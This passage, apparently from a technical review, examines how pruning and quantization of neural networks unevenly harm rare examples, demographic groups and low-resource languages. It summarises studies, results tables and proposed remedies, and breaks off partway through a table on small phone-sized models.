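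Even so, part of the argument carries over to an English-only test. If English supplied 90% of the training text and the model reached a minimum, the slope for English would be one-ninth of the slope for everything else combined. Text in a language with a 0.1% share could have a slope up to 999 times that of the remaining text. English scores would be among the least sensitive measures a developer could choose. In quantized language models, the choice of calibration data is another possible cause of unequal damage.

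Finally, the theory is about loss, but most studies report accuracy. A network's loss can rise without changing any predicted labels if its predictions stay on the same side of the decision boundary. The proofs also require a loss whose slope changes smoothly, and in ReLU networks the slope can change abruptly.

### Are rare cases stored in the weights that pruning removes?

The long-tail account starts from the fact that, in many datasets, a few kinds of example are common and a great many are rare. The rare kinds form the "long tail". *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that a network may have to memorize rare examples to be as accurate as possible on new data. If the training set contains only one photograph of an unusual breed of dog, the network can't learn a general rule for that breed. The best it can do is memorize the photograph's label, which helps when another dog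 of that breed appears.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, give the usual measure:

memorization score = (chance of the correct label when the example is in the training set) − (chance when it is left out)

If networks trained with the dog photograph label it correctly 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 15% of the time, the photograph's score is 0.80. A typical photograph of a common breed scores close to zero, because networks can learn to label it from the other photographs.

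*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* found pairs of similar-looking images in which memorizing the training image significantly improved accuracy on the test image. Most of these training and test images appeared in only one pair. If pruning erases the memory of one training image, the network may therefore misclassify one test image, which will hardly change an average over thousands of images.

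The evidence that compression erases these memories is mostly indirect. The correlation that Dam and colleagues found between memorized images and disagreements after compression doesn't show whether memorization or difficulty caused the disagreements. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) compared a linear model, which can't memorize rare examples, with a network of 66 million weights, which can. If memorization explains the network's advantage, deleting the most memorized examples from the training data should shrink it, but the advantage shrank only slightly.

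In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split the weights of some layers into components and deleted those along which the average loss curved least. When they edited three layers of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights, its verbatim recitation of a set of memorized training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. The model scored 95–106% of its original level on logical reasoning, but only 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory.

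Accuracy fell most on rare facts. On who runs a company, the rarest type of fact tested, it fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on a country's largest city changed by only a few points. The ranking by rarity is approximate because it comes from an earlier model trained on different data. The edit is also not a standard pruning method, and it visibly worsened the average, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

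The experiment also suggests how the two accounts fit together. Earlier studies had found that the loss around a memorized example is sharply curved. But each example is sensitive to a different direction in the weights, so these directions look flat when the loss is averaged over all the data. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 50 for 1% of the data and 0 for the rest, while another has a curvature of 2 for all the data. Their average curvatures are 0.5 and 2, so a method that removes whatever the average loss depends on least would remove the first. If this moved the weights by 0.2, the loss would rise by 1.0 for the 1% and by only 0.01 on average.

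### How could researchers tell the accounts apart?

The two explanations overlap, since a memorized example can also have high curvature, but they sometimes predict different results. If lost capacity is the cause, then among images with the same confidence and loss before pruning, the network's predictions should change more often for those with higher memorization scores. If the cause is closeness to the decision boundary, memorization scores should do little to help researchers predict these changes once they know how confident the network was.

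Another test would compare pruning with an equally large change that removes no weights, such as random noise, which leaves the network's capacity intact. If both did similar damage to rare groups, that would support the gradient-and-curvature account, while much greater damage from pruning, even after retraining, would support the long-tail account. Tran and colleagues repeated one group's images in training but did not prune the resulting networks. Pruning them would be a further test, because the extra copies change the group's gradient without adding new examples.

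Retraining a pruned network with more weight on the damaged group helps test whether the network still has the capacity to fit that group. If it can fit the group again, an absolute shortage of capacity didn't cause the damage. Researchers have tried versions of this retraining as a remedy, so some evidence already exists.

### Can developers correct the damage?

Tran and colleagues first propose training the network so that every group has the same gradient length and the same largest curvature. Recalculating both for every group throughout training is slow, so they also tested a simpler rule that gives every group the same loss. The full version took more than ten times as long. On photographs of house numbers, its overall accuracy was 85.7%, against 79.5% for the simpler rule, but on a UTKFace gender task the two were within a percentage point of each other.

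Applying the simpler rule to the pruned five-layer network had mixed results. After 90% pruning, the rule cut the gap between age groups from 13.4 to 5.0 points but lowered overall accuracy from 55.9% to 47.2%. After 70% pruning, it lowered accuracy by about 3 points and widened the gap from 15.2 to 16.3 points.

Hashemizadeh and colleagues object that equal losses are the wrong target, because the groups were seldom equal before pruning. They instead limit each group's excess drop, meaning the unequal damage to it. The developer sets a tolerance, for example 1 point, and retrains the pruned network as follows:

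1. Record the full network's accuracy for each group.
2. During retraining, estimate each group's current accuracy from its 40 most recent examples.
3. If a group's excess drop is above the tolerance, increase a penalty for that group. If it is below, reduce the penalty, but never below zero.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the average loss plus the penalized groups' excess losses.

The fourth step uses loss because accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful slope. Keeping 40 examples per group matters because a single batch of training images may contain very few from a small group.

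The researchers tested this on MobileNet-V2 networks that predict race from UTKFace images, with 92.5% of the weights removed. The table gives averages over five runs. "Worst excess drop" is the unequal damage to the group that suffered most.

| Network | "Others", training images | "Others", new images | Worst excess drop, training images | Worst excess drop, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not pruned | 99.5% | 29.2% | – | – |
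| Pruned, ordinary retraining | 69.4% | 28.5% | 25.3 points | 2.5 points |
| Pruned, equal losses | 82.5% | 30.9% | 12.5 points | 2.2 points |
| Pruned, limited excess drop | 95.4% | 31.8% | 1.1 points | 1.3 points |

On the training images, the limit worked almost completely. The network had enough weights left to fit the "Others" faces, though it fit the rest less well. Accuracy for Asian faces, for example, was 98.2% without the limit and 92.8% with it, and overall training accuracy was 95.1% without it and 93.4% with it. The pruned network seems to have had limited capacity, which ordinary retraining had used mainly to fit the larger groups.

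Pruning did little damage to accuracy on new images of "Others" because the unpruned network scored only 29.2% on them, where guessing among the five possible answers would score 20%. The network had memorized the training faces in this group without learning to recognize new ones, perhaps because "Others" is a catch-all label. Relearning the training faces raised accuracy on new images by about 3 points, not much more than the usual variation between runs. Indian faces lost the most accuracy on new images after ordinary retraining, 6.9 points, and the limit reduced this loss to 4.4 points.

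In other tests, the improvement almost disappeared on new images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the limit reduced the worst excess drop from 3.0 to 1.6 points on training images but only from 14.3 to 13.8 on new ones. Part of the excess drop on new images is probably noise, because the test set has only 100 images per class and the measure takes the worst of the 100 classes.

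Which remedy looks better also depends on whether the aim is to help the worst-served group or to make the damage more equal. Hashemizadeh and colleagues removed 99% of the weights from a model trained on FairFace, another collection of face photographs. Accuracy on new images of Latino or Hispanic people, the group with the lowest accuracy, fell from 58.1% to 50.9% with ordinary retraining, 50.3% with the limited excess drop and 54.8% with equal losses. Overall accuracy was about 65% in each case. Equal losses helped this group most but scored slightly worse on unequal damage.

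The worst excess drop grew when the researchers kept the version of the network with the highest average test accuracy, a common practice, instead of the last version. On UTKFace at 90% sparsity, it rose from 8.7 to 40.6 points on training images and from 2.2 to 5.3 points on new ones. The results varied widely between runs, but they suggest that choosing a network by its average accuracy can add to the damage.

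Limiting the excess drop takes little extra computation. On CIFAR-100, a typical run took about 64 minutes, 2% longer than ordinary retraining. The code for FairGRAPE, which scores every weight separately for each group, took more than 90 hours on UTKFace. But limiting the excess drop requires a group label for every training image and retraining after pruning, which developers of very large language models often avoid.

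## Do multilingual models lose rare languages first when pruned?

Early studies of pruning across languages looked at machine translation. In 2021 Ahia and colleagues trained separate models, each with about 60 million weights, to translate English into Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and German. The training text came from religious magazines. In the main comparison every language had 200,000 sentence pairs, so German had no advantage in data. The researchers gradually removed the smallest weights during training until 50–98% were gone.

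They tested each model on two sets of sentences from the same magazines: sentences that were frequent across the African-language editions, and a random sample, which contained more unusual sentences. They scored the translations with BLEU, which rates how closely a translation matches a human one from 0 to 100. With up to 80% of the weights removed, the models kept at least 95% of their BLEU in every language. From 90% on, quality fell sharply, and it fell further on the random sentences than on the frequent ones. On the frequent sentences, all four languages declined at about the same rate. So when each language had its own model and the same amount of data, pruning damaged the translation of rare sentences more than common ones, but it did not damage some languages more than others.

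Raters barely noticed the loss when they scored 500 pairs of translations from the unpruned and 90% pruned models on a six-point scale. On the random sentences, the average rating fell from 3.80 to 3.66 for German, stayed the same for Yoruba and Hausa, and rose from 3.81 to 3.85 for Igbo.

Models with 90% of their weights removed generally translated unfamiliar text, such as software documentation and web pages, better than unpruned models did in all four languages. This is probably because the unpruned models had memorized their narrow training text. On the least typical German training sentences, the unpruned model scored 62 BLEU and the pruned one 25, but on the least typical sentences in the random test set they scored 22.4 and 23.1. Pruning still hurt atypical sentences more on the frequent test set, where scores fell by 2 points for the least typical sentences and 0.5 for the most typical.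 The advantage on unfamiliar text disappeared when the German model was trained on its full 1.9 million sentence pairs.

### What happened when 100 languages shared one model?

Languages in a multilingual model share weights, so a weight that matters little for most of them may still matter for one. In *What Do Compressed Multilingual Machine Translation Models Forget?*, Mohammadshahi, Nikoulina and colleagues (2022) compressed M2M-100, a model with 12 billion weights that translates directly between 100 languages. They removed the smallest weights in each layer without retraining, and separately tried 8-bit quantization.

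| | Full model | 8-bit | 30% pruned | 45% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality (a multilingual version of BLEU) | 22.44 | 22.31 | 20.95 | 15.12 |
| Change in quality | – | −0.6% | −6.6% | −32.6% |
| Sentences that got much worse | – | 268 | 1,521 | 10,314 |
| Sentences that got much better | – | 308 | 863 | 1,455 |
| Gender gap | 17.4% | 18.2% | 21.7% | 29.0% |
| Word-sense bias | 72.4 | 74.0 | 72.4 | 74.1 |

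The researchers sorted the languages into four classes by how many sentence pairs they had with English, from at most 100,000 (very low) to more than 100 million (high). They put each language pair in the class of whichever language had less data. At 30% pruning, classes with less data lost a larger share of their quality. The paper plots these losses but doesn't print the figures. At 45% pruning, some language pairs lost more than half their quality. Quantization reduced quality much less in every class, although a few language pairs still changed a lot.

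Compression damaged translation into rare languages more than translation out of them. The language pairs that both pruning and quantization damaged most included French to Zulu, Danish to Xhosa and Arabic to Igbo.

The averages also give the rarest languages little weight. Mohammadshahi and colleagues kept only the translation directions where the full model worked reasonably well, about 3,760 of the 10,100 in the test collection. Languages in the very-low class appear in about 29% of all directions but only 12% of those kept. The filter excludes directions where translation was already too poor to get much worse, but it also means the 6.6% figure mostly reflects better-served languages.

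Many of the sentences that got much worse were translated into the wrong language. At 45% pruning this happened to 30% of them, compared with 6% of the same sentences before pruning. Other translations were unrelated to the original. The full model sometimes made this mistake too, and pruning could correct it. For example, the full model translated an Afrikaans sentence about railway sleepers as a list of vegetables, while the pruned model translated it properly. Most such gains were in medium-resource languages. The researchers suspect that the training data for these languages contained many mismatched sentence pairs, which the full model had memorized. Even at 45% pruning, fewer than 12,000 of the millions of translations changed this much, so they account for little of the change in the average.

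The gender test used English sentences in which a pronoun shows whether, for example, a doctor is a man or a woman. The translation has to carry that over into one of ten languages that mark gender. The gap in the table is

(score for men − score for women) / (score for men + score for women)

and zero means that the model handles both equally well. The gap grew with pruning, but not everywhere. At 30% pruning it doubled in French, from 13.9% to 29.0%, and shrank slightly in Spanish, from 5.8% to 4.9%. French has plenty of training data, so language-level averages can hide damage to a group of people even in a well-served language.

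The evidence on word senses is weaker. The test measured how much a model favours the common meanings of ambiguous words, such as "shot", in five high-resource languages. This bias rose by 1.6 points under quantization and 1.7 points at 45% pruning, but did not change at 30% pruning.

### Why did some low-resource languages gain?

In *Intriguing Properties of Compression on Multilingual Models*, Ogueji, Ahia and colleagues (2022) found that pruning improved results in many languages. They took mBERT, a model with 177 million weights already trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, and trained it further to find the names of people, places and organizations in 40 of them. The training sets ranged from 20,000 sentences for languages such as English to 100 for Yoruba, Burmese and Javanese. As in the 2021 study, they pruned the model gradually during training.

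At 50–70% sparsity, 26 of the 40 languages scored slightly higher than without pruning, including all three with only 100 training sentences. Above 70%, the languages with the least training data lost the most, both in points and as a share of their unpruned scores. These sparsity figures exclude the embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers, which holds about half of mBERT's weights. Pruning 70% of the other weights therefore removed only about a third of the model.

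Training on all the languages together also reduced the losses from pruning. In ten languages, the researchers compared the joint model with models trained on one language each. The joint model scored higher at almost every level of sparsity, and its scores fell much less at high levels, probably because training on the other languages helped those with few examples.

The unpruned model seems to have memorized names. When the researchers replaced the names in the test sentences with other names of the same kind, its score fell close to zero, while the pruned models kept most of theirs. Pruning the embeddings as well removed this benefit.

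Retraining plausibly explains much of the apparent conflict between the three studies. Ahia et al. and Ogueji et al. kept training their models during pruning, so the remaining weights could partly compensate for those removed. Moderate pruning also limited memorization, which helped where the training text was small, narrow or noisy. In these two studies, rare sentences or languages lost the most only when very few weights remained. M2M-100 was pruned without retraining, and its rarest languages were already losing the most at 30% sparsity. However, this explanation is untested, because the studies also differ in task and model size, and none of them compared pruning with and without retraining.

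### What does pruning do to large language models?

Developers seldom retrain large language models after pruning, so the closest precedent is M2M-100, which was also pruned without retraining. Wanda, a common pruning method, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its inputs on the calibration text, then removes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight whose inputs are strong only in a language missing from that text will get a low score.

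Choenni and Titov (2025), in *M-Wanda*, tested the method on six models with 1 to 8 billion weights in 15 languages. Even with all 15 languages in the calibration text, removing half the weights of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 raised its average perplexity from 11.4 to 19.6. Perplexity rose most in under-represented languages, typically those outside the Indo-European family. English did not deteriorate in the same way when the calibration text was entirely English. The ranking of languages is less certain than the overall damage, because the comparison uses absolute rises in perplexity, which tend to be larger where perplexity was already high.

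A pruning method that scores better in English can do worse on average across languages. On the same Llama model, a newer method called RIA slightly beat Wanda in English, with a perplexity of 25.05 against 25.16, but was worse when averaged over the 15 languages, at 20.45 against 19.59. For multilingual use, pruning a large model may also have little advantage over using a smaller one. Averaged across languages, the 8-billion-weight model with half its weights removed did no better on the test tasks than the unpruned 3-billion-weight model.

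The measured loss also depends on the type of test. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B and asked it questions in nine languages. When the model had to write its own answers, accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Multiple-choice accuracy on the same kind of question fell much less, from 90.0% to 86.8% on average.

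The full model answered some questions correctly both as multiple choice and in writing. After pruning, it could still pick the right option but no longer write the answer for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. The knowledge was often still in the model. When it could no longer write the answer, the correct first token typically ranked third or fourth among its candidates, down from first. Showing the model one worked example cut the loss in Swahili from 23.5 to 5.5 points.

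When the pruned model's top answer was wrong, ten random attempts included the right one 59% of the time in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu, so the model may actually have lost more of its knowledge in those two languages. Strict marking may exaggerate some of the losses, though. In the paper's example, the full model dates the discovery of the Azores to "Around 1427" and the pruned model to "the 15th century", which is marked wrong even though it is only less precise.

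### Do parts that look unused on English serve other languages?

Layer pruning gives one way to check, because researchers can see which layers it would keep for each language. A common score, Block Influence, measures how much a layer changes the direction of the vectors passing through it. Layers that change it little are candidates for removal.

In *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), Pandhare and Dhoka calculated this score on English, Hindi, Marathi and Tamil text for three models with 1 to 3 billion weights. The late layers scored 21–56% higher on the Indian languages than on English, so English text made these layers look less useful than they were.

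The overall rankings were still very similar, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, but a difference of one layer could do a lot of damage. When the researchers removed six of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B using the English ranking, they removed layer 26, near the end. Using the rankings for the Indian languages, they removed layer 13 instead. Average perplexity in the three Indian languages rose by 89% with the English ranking and by 31% with one that averaged English, Hindi and Marathi. Tamil benefited too, although it was not included in that average. Gemma-2-2B showed the same pattern.

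When two of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers were removed, the averaged ranking gave better results than the English ranking in Hindi and Marathi, but its perplexity in Tamil was 17.5 times as high. Both rankings did worse than removing two layers at random. The score used to rank layers can therefore show a difference between languages and still be a bad guide to which layers to remove.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains dozens or hundreds of sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. These models use little compute for their size but need a lot of memory, which developers can save by deleting whole experts. One method, REAP, deletes the experts that score lowest on a set of calibration text. For each token that reaches an expert, it multiplies the weight the router gives the expert by the size of the expert's output, and the expert's score is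 the average of these products. Suppose an expert's output always has size 10, and the router gives it a weight of 0.05 on English tokens and 0.4 on Lithuanian ones. The expert scores 0.5 on English text and 4 on Lithuanian text, so a developer who calibrated only on English could delete an expert that is important for Lithuanian.

Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, found that pruning harmed Lithuanian far more than English. Lithuanian makes up 0.17% of a recent large web crawl, and English 42.6%. They pruned four models with 26 to 35 billion weights and tested them on the same 900 multiple-choice reading questions in both languages. When they used English text to choose which quarter of the experts to remove, the median loss was 1.7 points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. In the worst case, Qwen3-30B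 fell from 94.3% to 93.3% in English and from 89.9% to 22.3% in Lithuanian, where guessing would score 25%.

They then repeated the pruning with Lithuanian calibration text. These are averages over the four models with a quarter of the experts removed:

| | Experts chosen on English text | Experts chosen on Lithuanian text |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss on English text | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Rise in loss on Lithuanian text | 55.2% | 3.2% |
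| Share of English use that the removed experts had handled | 13.6% | 15.3% |
| Share of Lithuanian use that the removed experts had handled | 20.2% | 12.2% |

The two versions had 90–94% of their experts in common, so a small number of experts caused most of the difference between them. Many of these were near the end of the network. In the last layers, the eight most used experts accounted for 55–72% of the router's choices for Lithuanian text but only 19–39% for English. Pruning on English text removed an average of one to three of those eight Lithuanian experts per layer, depending on the model.

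The link between lost experts and lost accuracy is a correlation, and it has exceptions. Gemma 4 lost a larger share of the experts' work for Lithuanian than Qwen3-30B did but kept more of its accuracy. Rasymas and Kvedaras cite a more direct experiment on Qwen3-30B, in which other researchers switched off the experts that only one language used. Switching them off in the early and late layers mainly hurt performance in that language, while doing so in the middle layers had very little effect.

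The choice of text doesn't fully explain why Lithuanian lost more than English. Even when Lithuanian text determined which experts stayed, Lithuanian lost 3 points more than English with a quarter of the experts removed and 5 points more with half removed. Lithuanian's lower starting score doesn't explain the gap with a quarter removed, because among questions that a model had answered correctly in both languages before pruning, more answers went wrong in Lithuanian in all eight comparisons.

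The pruned models also made some of the same mistakes as M2M-100. When half the experts were removed based on English text, 59% of translations into Lithuanian contained more English words than Lithuanian ones. With lighter pruning, the models mostly wrote in Lithuanian, but about a third of the words in their finished translations appeared in neither the human translations nor the unpruned models' output. Many of these words were probably invented.

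### Why do other studies find little damage?

Two other studies of expert pruning report much better results. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026), Salim, Wu and colleagues used English text to prune OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and tested it on exam-style questions in English, Arabic, German, French, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. Moderate pruning did little harm in any of these languages. The mismatch between the pruning language and the test language seemed to matter more only when few experts remained.

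Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, removed half the experts from the same model and kept those it used most when translating. Average translation quality across five languages fell only from 0.942 to 0.930 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three of the five (Russian, Spanish and Mandarin) were not used to choose the experts. As with M2M-100, pruning did more damage when the model had to write in a language other than English. With 69% of the experts removed, quality fell from 0.926 to 0.819 for translation out of English and from 0.958 to 0.899 for translation into it.

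These results don't contradict the Lithuanian ones, because all the languages left out of the calibration text were high-resource. Martin and colleagues did include Bengali and Egyptian Arabic, but they used text in both languages to choose which experts to keep. They also kept more experts in the layers where routing differed most between English and other languages, mainly the first and last few. Salim and colleagues relied on multiple-choice questions, the format in which Wen and colleagues found that pruning damage shows least.

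There is little evidence on the rarest languages. Lithuanian is an official EU language with enough text for the unpruned models to answer 74–91% of the reading questions correctly. None of the three expert-pruning studies tested Yoruba, Igbo or Hausa, and the layer-pruning study covered only small models. A useful next study would prune one model with the same English text and test it in German, Lithuanian and Yoruba. Without such a comparison, researchers can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the languages and how much from the models, the pruning methods and the tests.

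## Do quantized language models lose more in other languages than in English?

Quantizing M2M-100 to 8 bits did much less damage than pruning it. In large language models, 8-bit quantization does little measurable damage in most languages. At 4 bits, other languages usually lose more than English, but the gap varies a lot between models and tests, and sometimes English loses more.

Marchisio and colleagues at Cohere carried out the first broad study of this question in 2024. They tested four of the company's multilingual models: Command R+ (103 billion weights), Command R (35 billion) and two sizes of Aya 23 (35 and 8 billion). The Command tests covered ten languages and the Aya tests up to 23. The models officially support nearly all of these languages, so the study has no results for languages such as Yoruba or Igbo, where the researchers expected larger losses.

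The Command models answered multiple-choice exam questions machine-translated from English, solved school maths problems, translated to and from English, and replied to prompts that tested whether they would write in the language the user wanted. This table gives the average change as a percentage of each language's full-precision score, excluding maths, which was available in only some of the languages.

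| Model and quantization | German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese | Arabic, Japanese, Korean, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 103B, 8-bit weights | −0.1% | −0.1% |
| 103B, 8-bit weights and activations | −0.7% | −0.9% |
| 103B, 4-bit weights, one scale per group | −0.4% | −0.7% |
| 103B, 4-bit weights, one scale per column | −0.7% | −1.9% |
| 35B, 8-bit weights | −0.2% | 0.0% |
| 35B, 8-bit weights and activations | +1.3% | +1.3% |
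| 35B, 4-bit weights, one scale per group | −0.4% | −1.5% |

At 4 bits, the languages that don't use the Latin alphabet lost more, and the paper presents this as a difference between scripts. But the five Latin-script languages are also all Indo-European, and most of them have more text on the web than the other four, so the table can't show whether script, language family or amount of text explains the larger losses.

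In the Aya tests, the losses divided less clearly by script and language family. 4-bit quantization lowered the 8-billion-parameter Aya model's reading-comprehension scores by an average of 8.1% in Latin-script languages and 9.1% in the others. Scores fell most in Korean (17.1%), but they fell more in Turkish (13.8%) and Italian (11.2%), which both use the Latin alphabet, than in Chinese (8.3%) or Arabic (5.6%).

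Marchisio and colleagues also compared losses with the amount of training text in each language. Cohere hadn't published its models' training mix, so they used each language's share of mC4, a public collection of web text, as a stand-in. In the 103B model, languages with less text tended to lose more, and the pattern was clearer under heavier compression. R², the share of the variation between languages that a straight-line fit accounts for, rose from 0.24 with 8-bit weights to 0.63 with 4-bit weights.

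That fit covers only nine languages and leaves out English. The 0.63 comes from the cruder 4-bit version, with one scale per column. A line fitted to the published figures for the version with one scale per group, which is closer to what developers normally use, has an R² of about 0.4. At 8 bits there was hardly any loss to explain, since no language lost more than 0.4%.

### Did English lose less?

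Three of the tasks had an English version. With 4-bit weights and one scale per group, the results were:

| Task | 103B, English | 103B, other languages | 35B, English | 35B, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | −1.7% | −1.5% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Maths problems | −4.4% | −3.0% | −2.2% | −13.1% |
| Replying in the user's language | 0.0% | 0.0% | +0.4% | −0.4% |
| Average | −2.0% | −1.5% | −1.2% | −5.2% |

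The larger model lost slightly more in English than in other languages. The smaller model lost over four times as much in other languages as in English, but almost all of that gap comes from maths. On exam questions, both models lost about as much in English as in the other languages.

Script doesn't explain the maths losses either. The 35B model's maths score fell from 56.6% to 47.2% in German and from 44.4% to 36.7% in Chinese, relative losses of 16.7% and 17.3%. More likely, maths scores fall because the model has to write out several steps to solve a problem, and one mistake can spoil the answer. Wen and colleagues found a similar gap between written and multiple-choice answers after pruning.

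Maths scores are also noisy. When the 8-billion-weight Aya model was quantized to 4 bits, its Japanese score fell from 12.8% to 7.2%, a relative loss of 43.8%. The scores are multiples of 0.4 points, which implies 250 problems per language, so the model solved 14 fewer Japanese problems. Its Chinese score rose from 32.8% to 36.0%. The researchers ran each Aya evaluation only once.

A better quantization method can reduce losses across languages without making them more equal. When Marchisio and colleagues used one scale per group instead of one per column in the 103B model, the maths loss fell from 8.0% to 1.8% in German, Spanish and French, and from 10.2% to 4.9% in Japanese and Chinese. The gap between the two sets of languages grew from 2.2 to 3.1 points, though with so few languages that could be chance.

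### Did people notice damage that the tests missed?

The paper's best-known claim is that automatic tests severely underestimate the damage. Its abstract compares a 1.7% average drop in Japanese on automatic tasks with a 16.0% drop reported by human evaluators. Both figures are for the 103B model at 4 bits with grouped scales, but they measure different things.

The 1.7% is a change in test scores, and most of it comes from maths. Without maths, the Japanese average fell by 0.4%. The 16.0% comes from a comparison of two answers. Native-level speakers saw a prompt and two answers in random order, one from the full-precision model and one from the quantized model, and chose the better one. The quantized model won 42% of the Japanese comparisons. Two equally good models should each win half, so the researchers calculated

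(42 − 50) / 50 = −16%

A win rate shows how often one answer is better, but not by how much. If every answer from the quantized model were slightly worse and the raters always noticed, its win rate would be zero and the reported drop would be 100%. So a 16% drop in win rate isn't ten times as bad as a 1.7% drop in test scores.

The figure from human evaluation is also imprecise. With 150 prompts per language, the 95% margin of error on a win rate is about 8 points. Dividing by 50 to get the abstract's scale doubles the margin to about 16 points, so the Japanese result is compatible with a loss anywhere from almost zero to about 32%.

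People weren't the only judges. The researchers also gave the same pairs of answers to GPT-4 and to a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The three disagreed about which language had suffered most:

| Judge | French | Spanish | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −16.6% | −4.6% | −16.0% | −4.6% |
| GPT-4 | −10.5% | −16.6% | −15.3% | −5.8% |
| Reward model | −17.0% | +2.0% | 0.0% | −15.6% |

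The human raters' result for English was −7.4%, and its difference from the Japanese result is well within the margin of error. The order reversed on a second set of 150 easier prompts, where raters slightly preferred the quantized model in Japanese (+2.6%) but rated it worse in English (−10.0%).

The ratings give better evidence that quantization made the answers worse overall. Across the four languages other than English, the quantized model won 44.8% of 600 comparisons on the harder prompts. The margin of error is about 4 points if the comparisons are independent, so the shortfall from 50% probably isn't due to chance. People may well notice damage that multiple-choice tests miss, but these ratings don't show that the damage was greater in Japanese or any other language than in English.

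### Why did translation from Malayalam suffer so much?

Marie and Fujita studied more languages and heavier compression. They tested five models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, compressed to 4 and 2 bits, on translation between English and 55 other languages and dialects. Their paper gives scores for six languages, from French and Japanese to Malayalam and Zulu. They scored the translations with COMET, a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation.

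At 4 bits, the largest difference between languages was in Llama-3.1-8B. With NF4, it lost 0.3 COMET points when translating from French into English and 9.7 when translating from Malayalam. AutoRound, the fourth quantization method, uses sample text to adjust how each weight is rounded. These are the scores for all four methods.

| Llama-3.1-8B, into English | French | Japanese | Polish | Bengali | Malayalam | Zulu |
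|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 81.6 | 79.3 | 79.1 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 58.4 |
| GGUF, 4-bit | 81.7 | 78.5 | 78.9 | 68.0 | 68.8 | 57.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 81.0 | 78.2 | 78.3 | 68.2 | 62.5 | 57.0 |
| AutoRound, 4-bit | 81.2 | 77.7 | 78.5 | 61.0 | 67.1 | 57.0 |
| NF4, 4-bit | 81.3 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 64.5 | 62.1 | 56.3 |

Marie and Fujita's warning about comparing translation scores across languages applies to COMET too, so we can't conclude that Malayalam lost 32 times as much quality as French. COMET can also give high scores to text that isn't a translation, including empty output and text left in the original language.

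Comparing methods within one language pair avoids the first problem. The loss when translating from Malayalam was 3.0 points with GGUF and 9.7 with NF4, while the choice of method made almost no difference to French speakers. No method was best for every language. AWQ did much better than AutoRound when translating from Bengali but much worse from Malayalam.

The choice of model mattered at least as much. Qwen3-8B is about the same size as Llama-3.1-8B, but its Malayalam score fell only 0.9 points with NF4, from 82.5 to 81.6. The fragility was therefore in Llama's ability to translate Malayalam, not in the language itself. Qwen3 officially supports Malayalam and Llama 3.1 doesn't, but that can't fully explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Japanese or Polish either, and they lost at most 1.6 points with any method.

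Marie and Fujita conclude that the lower a language's score is before quantization, the more quantization hurts it. Most of their results fit this pattern, but Zulu started far below Malayalam and lost only 0.6 to 2.1 points, which may be because a very low score has less room to fall.

The damage also depended on the direction of translation. In Llama-3.1-8B, NF4 lowered scores by 2.0 points for translation into Malayalam and by 9.7 points for translation out of it. In M2M-100, by contrast, pruning did the most damage to translation into rare languages.

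At 2 bits the losses were much larger and followed the amount of training text more closely. Three sizes of Qwen3, quantized with GGUF, translated from English with these scores:

| Model | French | Japanese | Bengali | Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 74.2 → 66.2 | 80.4 → 69.4 | 50.1 → 30.8 | 35.9 → 23.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.8 → 79.2 | 85.7 → 83.7 | 76.1 → 59.9 | 57.9 → 40.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.7 → 80.5 | 87.1 → 86.0 | 80.0 → 74.7 | 65.4 → 56.1 |

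The 2-bit Qwen3-8B translates French almost as well as the original model, but its Bengali translations are much worse. The largest model lost less in every language, but the quantization method still mattered at this size. Even in Japanese, 2-bit AutoRound cut Qwen3-8B's score from 85.7 to 47.0.

When Llama-3.1-8B translated from Bengali into English, the 2-bit GGUF version scored higher on COMET than the 4-bit one, 70.2 against 68.0, which is hard to explain. A separate experiment confirmed this with a simpler measure, which counts the letter sequences that a translation shares with a human one. On that measure, the full model scored 32.6, the 4-bit model 18.7 and the 2-bit model 34.3. The 4-bit version evidently failed in some way that its COMET score mostly didn't reflect. It may often have produced text that wasn't an English translation, which COMET can score too highly.

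### What happens in models small enough for a phone?

In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, Soualhi (2026) tested four newer models of the size people run on phones: Google's Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, and the 2- and 4-billion-weight versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Each model answered the same exam-style questions in eight languages, before and after 4-bit quantization with NF4. Soualhi turned off the models' lengthy reasoning before answers. Each question had ten possible answers, so guessing would score 10%.

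| Language | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen 3.5 2B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.3 → 52.4 | 65.5 → 61.2 | 50.3 → 44.9 | 66.0 → 66.2 |
| Chinese | 39.6 → 39.5 | 54.4 → 50.3 | 44.9 → 36.4 | 61.9 → 58.3 |
| Russian | 51.4 → 44.7 | 58.5 → 52.9 | 23.6 → 7.5 | 61.2 → 62.8 |
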